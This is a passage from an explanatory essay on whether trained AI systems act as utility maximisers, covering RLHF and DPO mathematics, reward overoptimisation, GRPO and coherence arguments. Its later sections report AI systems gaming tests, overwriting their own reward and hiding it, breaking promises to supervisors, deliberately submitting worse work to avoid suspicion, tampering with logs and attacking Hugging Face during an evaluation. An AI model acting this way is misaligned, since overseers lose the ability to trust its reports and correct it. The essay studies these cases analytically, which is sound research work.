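where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)].

The policy does not affect the first term. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is 0 only when they are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, the starting policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

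Suppose the starting policy gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and 0.3 × e = 0.815, so the best policy gives the second answer 54% of the time. With β = 0.25, the second weight is 0.3 × e⁴ = 16.4, and the best policy gives the second answer 96% of the time. A policy that maximised reward alone would always give the second answer. At β = 1, that policy would score 1 − ln(1/0.3) = −0.20 on the full objective, compared with 0.30 for the starting policy and 0.42 for the best policy.

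An agent that maximises J is not an expected-utility maximiser in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense. The expected utility of a mixture lies between the utilities of its ingredients, so an agent that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms never strictly prefers a mixture to all of them. J ranks the 54% mixture above giving either answer for certain, which violates the independence axiom. Rawat describes a more natural reading, in which the starting policy is a prior belief about how to answer and the reward is evidence that updates it.

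This argument weakens as β shrinks, because the best policy then comes close to always giving the highest-scoring answer. A second reason to doubt that the assistant maximises the reward model's score is that the reward model is a separate network, which the finished assistant does not normally run when it answers a user. An exception is best-of-n sampling, in which software draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The combined system then uses the reward model much as AlphaZero uses its value estimates, although it compares only finished answers.

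### Constants that make no difference

Suppose a developer adds 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt. The differences in reward between answers stay the same, so the Bradley–Terry probabilities don't change. The best policy doesn't change either, because every answer's weight is multiplied by e^(5/β), and this factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states both results for any added amount that depends only on the prompt.

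Like the constant for "recovery" in a language model's loss, this freedom distinguishes the reward from a utility function. An agent that cared about users would rather receive a prompt from someone who has just recovered from an illness than from someone who has just fallen ill. The comparisons don't measure this preference, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model trained on them therefore gives an assistant no reason to prefer one kind of conversation to another or to bring that kind about.

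InstructGPT's training stayed within this limit because each episode ended after one answer. If a developer instead adds up rewards over a long conversation, the assistant's early answers influence which prompts come later. Training can then reinforce answers that lead to prompts with higher rewards, even when the differences in reward between prompts are arbitrary.

### A reward without a reward model

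Rafailov and colleagues use these facts to do without the second network. The formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward, as in the derivation above. The unknown Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. The Bradley–Terry loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l then becomes

−ln σ(β ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π₀(l)]),

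where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowers this loss by gradient descent on a fixed set of comparisons. It makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the starting policy, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy currently gets most wrong.

The quantity β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] is the *implicit reward*. In the example with β = 1, the second answer rose from 30% to 53.8%, so its implicit reward is ln(0.538/0.3) = 0.58. The first fell from 70% to 46.2%, so its implicit reward is −0.42. The gap between them is 1, the same as between the original rewards.

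The mathematics doesn't imply that the network contains a hidden goal, though the paper's subtitle could suggest one by saying that a language model is "secretly a reward model". An observer calculates the implicit reward by comparing the probabilities of two networks, and the trained network doesn't have to represent it. The implicit reward also depends on the network that training started from. If the same finished assistant had started from even odds, the gap in implicit reward would be ln(0.538/0.462) = 0.15 instead of 1. Any two language models that give positive probability to the same answers have an implicit reward between them, even if they differ only because someone trained one of them to write like a pirate.

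### Optimising a proxy too far

A reward model is a proxy for raters' judgements, and a high score can come from either a good answer or an error in the model. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the outputs.

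At first the gold score rose with the proxy score. Later it fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to 0 when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d. In those runs the penalty for leaving the starting policy had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

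Best-of-n selection changes none of the language model's parameters, yet the answers still get worse. Over-optimisation therefore requires only a flawed score and strong selection, and can occur even if the assistant hasn't adopted the score as its goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which don't use a reward model, taking GPT-4's judgements as the stand-in for quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits these results well.

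Random error explains part of the effect. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 2 points above average in true quality. But more selection would still improve the answers somewhat, so this kind of error cannot explain why the gold score falls. The score falls only if the proxy goes wrong in particular ways at the extremes.

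More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When data is the bottleneck, 500 times as many comparisons should raise the gain by only about 40%. The square root of log M fitted the smallest proxy's results with an R² of 0.992, but plain log M reached 0.990, so the slowness of the growth is better established than its exact shape. The gold standard was again a network, and the law has yet to face human raters.

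Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Suppose that a robot's owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy omits the kitchen. If the robot must follow a fixed plan, switching to a plan that does better on the proxy never leaves the owner worse off. If the robot can randomise, it sometimes does. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 for the owner. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 and lowers the owner's to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is always hackable, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. They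 conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best seen as aids to learning a policy, not as specifications to optimise.

This shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will make it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained policies on proxy rewards in thousands of small artificial environments and found that the true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of their experiments. They explain the drop geometrically. At first, a policy can move in a direction that increases both rewards. When it reaches the limit of what the environment allows, it has to turn along that limit, and the best turn for the proxy may reduce the true reward.

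### Means and ends

Some errors would remain however many comparisons the developers collected. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the second explanation is true, an assistant that learns the first will cook more vegetables, when she would prefer healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to show that a choice reflects beliefs as well as goals. Decision theory represents the two separately, as probabilities and utilities, but a reward model combines them into one score.

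They use an environment with three states to show how much damage this can do. An agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose a full cycle takes 100 steps on average and the goal's reward is 200. Cycling then earns (200 − 1)/100 = 1.99 per step. Now suppose raters like to see the agent in the intermediate state, because it is on the way to the goal, and the learned reward there is 10 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, cycling earns 2.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state forever earns 10. The best policy under the learned reward therefore never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

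Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of means and ends has this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They also prove that a standard method of reward learning mixes the two completely, even with unlimited data, when raters judge single steps by where they lead. Potential-based shaping avoids this because the rewards it adds cancel out, whereas the learned reward accumulates with every step spent halfway to the goal.

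An earlier experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* produced the same behaviour. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, and its learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so it stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps its patients practising short abstentions and never cures them, because it would earn no more reward from a cured patient. Similarly, an agent that earns reward for steps towards its own shutdown might stay on to keep taking them.

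These cases all need rewards that accumulate over time. An assistant whose training episodes end after one answer cannot linger halfway, so the danger is greater for agents that work through long tasks or conversations. The theorems also describe the optimal policy for the learned reward, and training may not find that policy. The paper notes that its exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings.

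### Training on written principles

The basic method is still in use. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues described post-training as typically learning a reward model of users' preferences, explicitly or implicitly, though developers now also use rewards from automatic checks. The source of the comparisons has changed more. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a short list of written principles, and an AI's comparisons then replace human judgements of harmlessness. In a related method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an off-the-shelf language model chooses between answers directly. Rawat cites reports that RLAIF matches human feedback on summarisation and dialogue.

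This brings the objective closer to a utility function in one respect. A single document and a single labelling model may give more consistent choices than 40 contractors who often disagree. But a list that includes both honesty and kindness doesn't give their relative weights. The labelling model has to weigh them each time it chooses, so the weights come partly from its own training. Rawat points out that the preferences no longer trace back to any sample of people.

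Nothing else changes. The labelling model still compares answers to the same prompt, so the scores still rank texts and leave a free constant for every prompt. If a principle mentions consequences, such as harm, the labelling model has to predict what an answer will lead to, and the score depends on that prediction as well as on the principle.

Unlike an average of contractors' judgments, written principles are text that a language model can read and apply to a draft, as it does in the revision step of Constitutional AI. If a deployed assistant did this, it would consult its principles when it acts, much as a person consults rules, and the principles would not assign a number to any outcome. The assistant's choices might still fit a utility function, but finding out would require examining the choices themselves rather than the principles or the reward model.

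## Agents trained on tasks that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so developers need neither human raters nor a model of the raters' preferences. The program can run tests on a piece of code, or compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

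The resulting systems are agents in the ordinary sense. A coding agent reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and tries again until it submits its work. It can often run some tests itself, so unlike the CoinRun agent, it may have a good idea of its score before it finishes. It could be trying to complete the task, to pass the check, or to get the reward for passing, and in training these mostly happen together.

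### What a pass is worth

A reward of 1 for a pass looks like a statement of value, but its effect depends on how the other attempts went. In a common procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task. The procedure then converts each attempt's reward rᵢ into an *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

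The policy-gradient update uses the advantage in place of the reward R. It makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

*Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) trains a model to write tests for code, using groups of eight attempts. If two of the eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so a pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. This value changes with the number of attempts in the group that pass.

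| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | none failed |

The same working code therefore counts three times as much when two attempts pass as when six do, and it counts for nothing when they all pass. The rewards also have no effect when every attempt fails. In either case, a separate penalty for moving away from the starting policy may still change the network. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the update depends on the spread of rewards within a group, however many of the attempts were wrong.

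Suppose a designer sets the reward for a pass at 1,000 for repairing a hospital's software and 1 for repairing a game, because they think the hospital's software matters more. Every number in the table stays the same. Rescaling a utility function also leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but only if the same multiplier and constant apply to every outcome. Here each task can have a different multiplier and constant, so the rewards contain no information about how much one task matters compared with another.

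Dividing by the standard deviation also changes which improvements training favours. If p is the probability of passing a task, the average update with large groups is the slope of p, divided by √(p(1 − p)). This equals the slope of 2 arcsin √p. Raising p from 50% to 60% on one task adds more expected reward than raising it from 90% to 98% on another (0.10 against 0.08), but it adds less on the arcsine scale (0.20 against 0.36). An agent whose utility was the number of passes would therefore choose the first improvement, whereas the training procedure gives more weight to the second.

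Not every formula has this quirk. *VERPO* (2026) subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a pass is worth 0.75 when two of eight attempts pass and 0.25 when six do. Raising the reward for a pass from 1 to 1,000 would then make the updates 1,000 times larger. Engineers choose between these formulas based on how well training goes, and they could switch halfway through a run without changing their minds about what is valuable.

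### Gaming a test and seeking a reward

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that sorts any list of numbers, and three tests check it. The agent submits code that recognises the three test lists and returns the right answer for each. The code passes the tests but cannot sort any other list. This is specification gaming, and a person can identify it by reading the code.

An agent seeks reward when it chooses an action because it expects the action to bring reward, even if the intended task goes undone. The sorting agent might have written special cases for this reason. It might instead have learned a habit of writing them whenever it sees tests, because doing so worked in training, or it might have taken the tests to be a complete statement of what the user wanted.

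An agent can also seek reward without gaming the tests. If the tests are thorough, an agent that cares only about passing them will write a proper sorting function, and its code will look like that of an agent that wants to help.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever process scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition applies whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified. Turner's "reward optimiser" is a stricter notion because it requires the model to reliably put reward before the task.

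The most direct test is to let a model edit its own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task it had not been trained on, with access to the code that calculated its reward. The model overwrote the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never overwrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

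Turner cites the experiment as support for his view, though he gives the count as 8 in 33,000, which is closer to the number of concealed cases. Either count gives his view some support, because even after training that encouraged gaming, the model passed up a higher reward more than 99.8% of the time. An agent that mainly wanted reward and understood the code would have taken it. But the model may often have failed to notice the opportunity. The rise from zero also shows that training on mild forms of gaming can occasionally carry over to a form that nobody rewarded.

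### Turner's second look

In late 2025, Turner said that language models that game their tests had not refuted his 2022 essay, and he stands by its main claims. One is that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. Group normalisation supports this claim, at least for this kind of training. It can make a pass count for 1.73 in one group and 0 in another, so these numbers can hardly measure how much anyone values one.

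Turner withdrew one of his arguments that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward. He had argued that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in training, and that a system with no knowledge of reward at that stage would acquire other goals first, just as people value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. He had in mind a robot trained from scratch. A language model has already been trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If it thinks about reward during a task and then passes, the update can strengthen those thoughts along with its other thoughts.

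He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason. Models may also have learned from their training text that clever AIs try to get reward, and come to behave that way themselves. He also thinks developers could easily make a language model prioritise reward by instructing it to.

Turner nevertheless predicts that reward optimisation won't arise spontaneously. To prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a credible result in which a system trained by standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations to maximise reward, chooses more reward when it can't both get that and complete the task. The system would have to do so more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. To refute his second prediction, which is about the cause, the result would also have to hold for a model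 that had never read about AI, persist after stereotypes about badly behaved AIs were removed, or come with a credible analysis that traces it to reinforcement learning alone.

These conditions make the claim testable, but the last condition of the first prediction is narrower than Turner's definition. A model that lied to users whenever it expected a grader to reward lying would prefer reward to the task, but it would not refute the prediction unless it also interfered with the grading.

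He also warns against taking a model's written reasoning at face value. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may mean only that it wants to do well, or it may be repeating how AIs talk in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. The 2022 essay argued against only the last of these possibilities.

### Several motives for the same behaviour

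The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, starts from the same problem. It asks which patterns of thought would, by the actions they cause in training, bring about their own survival into the deployed system. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains (Redwood is an AI safety organisation), three broad families of motives do this about equally well:

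- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that leads closely to selection, such as reward.
- *Schemers* have a long-term goal, and they behave well in training because being selected will give them influence that they can use for it.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour, such as liking tidy code, wanting to please users and writing special cases for faulty tests.

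An optimal member of any family would game a test whenever that was to its advantage, so we cannot distinguish the families by whether they have gamed tests. Their members would behave differently in new situations. A reward-seeker asked to monitor another copy of itself would probably report that copy's misconduct if reporting earned it a reward. A schemer might stay silent because the other copy shares its goal.

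Reward is also only one of the things a fitness-seeker might want. In reinforcement learning with rewards at several steps, the procedure can strengthen an action according to its return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

which leaves out rewards that came earlier and discounts later ones by γ. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 at the next step. If it seeks reward over the whole episode it will wait, since 1.5 is more than 1. If it seeks the highest return on its present action it will take the 1, because the later reward is worth only 0.75 to that action. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode, and then the two agents behave identically. A third kind of fitness-seeker wants its present way of thinking to have influence in the deployed system, and would give up reward for that.

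"The system maximises reward" therefore covers several possible utility functions, which differ in how they rank outcomes that training may never present. It is also only one hypothesis. Redwood Research offers a reason to expect fitness-seekers more than schemers. A schemer has to keep checking that good behaviour serves its long-term goal, and training might remove a check that never changes what the schemer does. The reason to expect either rather than a kludge is that a single goal applies in every task, so every task can strengthen it.

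Neither argument settles the matter. The model's proponents concede that it leaves out how an AI's motives might change once it reflects on them, which could matter most. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls present misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly like fitness-seeking, and calls its own analysis speculative.

One proposed way to identify a reward-seeker is to truthfully offer the AI full control of its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should accept, because it doesn't care what the developers do afterwards. But the test works only if the AI believes the offer, and it has good reason to suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away. If developers train against failures in such tests, they may just teach the AI not to believe their offers.

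### When many tasks favour one motive

A simple mathematical model makes the argument about a single goal more precise. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a language model thinks about its grader in 1% of its attempts at some kind of task. It passes 60% of those attempts and 40% of the others. Its expected reward is

0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.402.

Training can raise the expected reward by making the model think about the grader more often or by improving its ordinary skill at the task. If each probability depends on its own parameter θ through 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as in the example of turning left, the slope of the expected reward is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.002 for the tendency to think about the grader and 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.238 for ordinary skill. Ordinary skill therefore improves about 120 times as fast, so it can catch up before thinking about the grader becomes common.

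If training now covers 100 kinds of task, and skill at one kind does not help with the others, the slope for each skill is still 0.238. But if the habit of thinking about graders carries over completely between tasks, its slopes add up to about 0.2 and grow as the habit spreads, so it now has a real chance of becoming dominant.

Simulations of a fuller version of this model give the same qualitative result. If reward-seeking helps at first and carries over between tasks better than ordinary skills do, training on a wide enough range of tasks produces a reward-seeker. This takes more kinds of task if reward-seeking is rarer to begin with. Turner withdrew his argument because language models learn about reward early. That early knowledge would make reward-seeking more common at the start.

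These results come from equations, and nobody has yet confirmed them in the training of a real language model. In the equations, every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and the two kinds of skill are separate. In practice, an agent that knows what a grader checks still has to be able to write the code, and some ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over widely. The equations do show what researchers would need to measure: how often reward-seeking occurs at the start, how much it helps, and how well it carries over.

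### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3, one of the company's reasoning models, increasingly reasoned about its graders during part of its training. They call this *metagaming*, which includes thinking about how a task is scored or whether anyone is supervising it.

Metagaming is weak evidence of a goal. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critique, quotes the researchers' own statements that metagaming is not in itself harmful and that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same period. A student who wonders what the examiner is looking for may still want to learn the subject. In the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one contributor observes that models often convince themselves that a bad action is what their developers really wanted.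 They would have little need to do that if they cared only about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for evidence beyond what models write about themselves. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader and the leaders wanted. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it.

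Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool that they needed to finish the task. With a version of o3 from late in training, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task done broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. With a version from earlier in training, the rates were 40% and 24%.

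The researchers set the grader against company leaders because changing only the belief about the grader might have led a helpful model to follow the grader on the assumption that its developers agreed. In their preliminary experiments, models did reason this way.

The results also extend to morally neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the late version of o3 followed the grader's preference more than the early version did, whichever authority's preference conflicted with it. The model's choices changed much less when the conflict was between users, company leaders and a fictional European law, with no grader involved. In two open models, training that rewarded tampering with tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preference on one coding choice. The shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only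 from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The late version of o3 changed its behaviour to suit its new belief about its grader, much as an agent does when it combines beliefs with a goal. This is better evidence of a goal than any amount of gaming. An agent with a fixed habit of breaking promises would go on breaking them whatever it believed about its grader, just as the umbrella program with a fixed rule kept its 50% threshold when somebody bought a lighter umbrella. The late version of o3 seems to have a strong tendency to give graders what they want in tasks of this kind, but a utility function would require much more, including a stable ranking across many outcomes and gambles.

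The size of the effect is uncertain. All the o3 results come from versions of the model in one training run, none of which had received safety training. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. When they tested it on models deliberately trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party. However, a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four evaluations. Biased documents might distort how strongly a model seems to favour the grader, but such bias could not easily explain why the preference grew between two versions trained on the same documents.

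Højmark and colleagues also collect findings from Anthropic's reports on its own models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, but this does not establish whether the model valued the reward.

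A case in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview does not fit the simplest form of reward-seeking well. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent seeking only the highest score would have submitted the correct answers, unless it expected someone to disqualify them. The model evidently considered that a person might check its work, as well as the score a program would assign.

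### Two events in the summer of 2026

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids.

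| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours shows how much the model's success on the stated measure differed from its success at the intended tasks. This is a large and well-documented case of specification gaming, but by itself it is weak evidence about motive. METR defines cheating by what the model did, and believes the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat. A helpful agent would respond to clearer instructions, but so would a reward-seeker that took them as a hint about the scoring.

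METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. In those cases the model is unlikely to have simply misunderstood what people wanted, since an agent has no reason to hide what it thinks they asked for. The concealment could still result from reward-seeking, scheming, or a learned habit of making work look good.

The other event is the July incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the six days its investigators spent working at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt, the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days working together to make the scorer accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into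 the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, and that the investigators thought the agents attacked to find out how the scorer worked.

This incident is closer to reward-seeking than the sorting function with three special cases. The agents worked for days towards a passing score, by means that nobody had planned for, so a fixed habit is a poor explanation. The attempt to tamper with logs is also close to the interference with scoring that Turner's prediction requires. But one incident in one evaluation cannot show a preference across diverse tasks, and no agent had to choose between solving the task without credit and getting credit without solving it. The agents may have treated a passing score as what it meant to finish the task.

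The agents' own words are also an unreliable guide to their motives. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The agents did not all behave alike. The discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one that declined to take part because it judged another agent's actions malicious. If that agent had cared only about its score, it would have had no reason to refuse unless it expected refusing to score better.

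## The claim that any competent agent must act as if it had a utility function

Most of the systems described so far do not have their training objective as a utility function. That would matter little to the argument for catastrophe if every sufficiently competent agent had to act as if it maximised some utility function. Coherence arguments try to show this without assuming anything about how the agent was built.

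### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any option for one it prefers. It holds A and has $10. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with A and $7. No utility function over A, B and C fits these choices, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

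The agent loses three dollars only if it considers each offer without regard to later ones. Suppose it knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, and knows that the trader will leave after any refusal. It can foresee that if it bought B, it would then buy A and end up with A and $7. It would rather keep C and $9. It therefore pays one dollar for C, which it prefers to A, and refuses B. Philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps to exploit agents that look ahead.

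Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a similar pump, with pizza toppings and a penny. The agent follows a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy, such as refusing every trade, would have been strictly better for it. Yudkowsky then extends the idea from circular preferences to rates of exchange. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, having given away 3 apples for nothing. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and her second only if it is worth at most 2. Yudkowsky argues that, in general, if no set of relative values fits an agent's trades, the agent could have rearranged them to get more of something it wants and no less of anything else.

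These values are an as-if utility function, and more than one set may fit the same choices. In another of his examples, a hospital administrator accepts every treatment that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000. No available treatment falls between those figures, so the administrator's choices are consistent with a price of $510,000 per life, for example, or $590,000.

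Preferences between gambles can lead to the same kind of waste. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let $0 have a utility of 0 and $5 million a utility of 1. No value of u($1 million) fits both preferences, because the first requires u($1 million) > 0.9 and the second requires 0.45 > 0.5 × u($1 million), so u($1 million) < 0.9.

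To exploit such a person, Yudkowsky imagines a coin flip that gives them either nothing or the prize set by a switch, which starts at $1 million for certain. Before the flip, they pay a penny to move the switch to a 90% chance of $5 million, because they prefer a 45% overall chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If they win the flip, they pay another penny to move it back. A person who foresaw this could avoid the waste, either by keeping the first penny or by resolving to leave the switch alone after paying it.

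Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent isn't visibly wasting things it wants, we can view it as having consistent probabilities and utilities. He says that a large family of theorems supports this conclusion and that no other framework has comparable support. But he admits in a footnote that his own examples are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

### A utility function for twitching

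The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour whatsoever, because an observer can always fit a function like the bottle cap's. In the version that Grace (2021) sets out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a creature lies on the ground and twitches. Let the outcomes be complete histories of the world, and define

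u(h) = 1 if, at every point in history h, the creature does what it would in fact do there, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

The creature always gets a utility of 1, and no other behaviour could do better. The same method works for the agent that paid three dollars to get back to A, which may have wanted to make those three trades. Grace compares the agent to a traveller who pays an airline to fly to Paris and then home again, without being exploited.

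A system that aimed to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply, as Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to disable its off switch. This creature has no such aim. If it never touches its off switch, Shah's function assigns it a 1 for leaving the switch alone. So the fact that some utility function fits a system does not imply that the system will seek resources or resist shutdown.

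Shah also makes the point with an imagined AI that can predict everything with certainty. If the argument for catastrophe is sound, it should presumably work for this AI too. But the axioms about gambles would hardly matter for it, and the rest require only that it rank outcomes consistently. It would be strange if a consistent ranking were enough to prove that the AI will take over the world.

### What counts as an outcome

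An obvious reply is that nobody meant utility functions like Shah's. Yudkowsky's examples involve pizza, fruit and money, and an agent that cares about those things loses by trading in circles. If utility must depend on the state of the world at a given time, the agent with A and $7 is worse off than it was with A and $10, whatever trades it made in between.

Shah answers that this restriction is an additional assumption, and that the conclusion depends on it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows outcomes to be states or whole histories, and some sensible goals concern histories. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. There might be no snapshot of the world that shows whether she succeeded, because records can get lost or falsified. Shah also doubts that restricting utility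 to states would be enough, unless the states include only features that humans care about. A complete snapshot would record the creature's exact position, for instance, and a utility function could assign a 1 to that position.

Preferences about actions can be useful too. Suppose a trading program's utility function assigns 1 to any history in which the program always makes the most profitable legal trade available and does nothing else, and 0 to all other histories. The program could be an excellent trader. A history in which its owners switch it off early still scores 1, unless it resists them. It might be harder to train than a program that simply maximises profit, because profit is easier to measure than legality.

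We can also give the claim content by specifying what a system would do in other circumstances. Many utility functions fit a robot that takes a red ball over a blue one. If it would also take blue over green and green over red, no utility function over colours fits its choices. Shah agrees that the claim then has content. But the argument was supposed to start from intelligence alone, and we can't work out what a future AI would choose in each case just from knowing that it will be intelligent.

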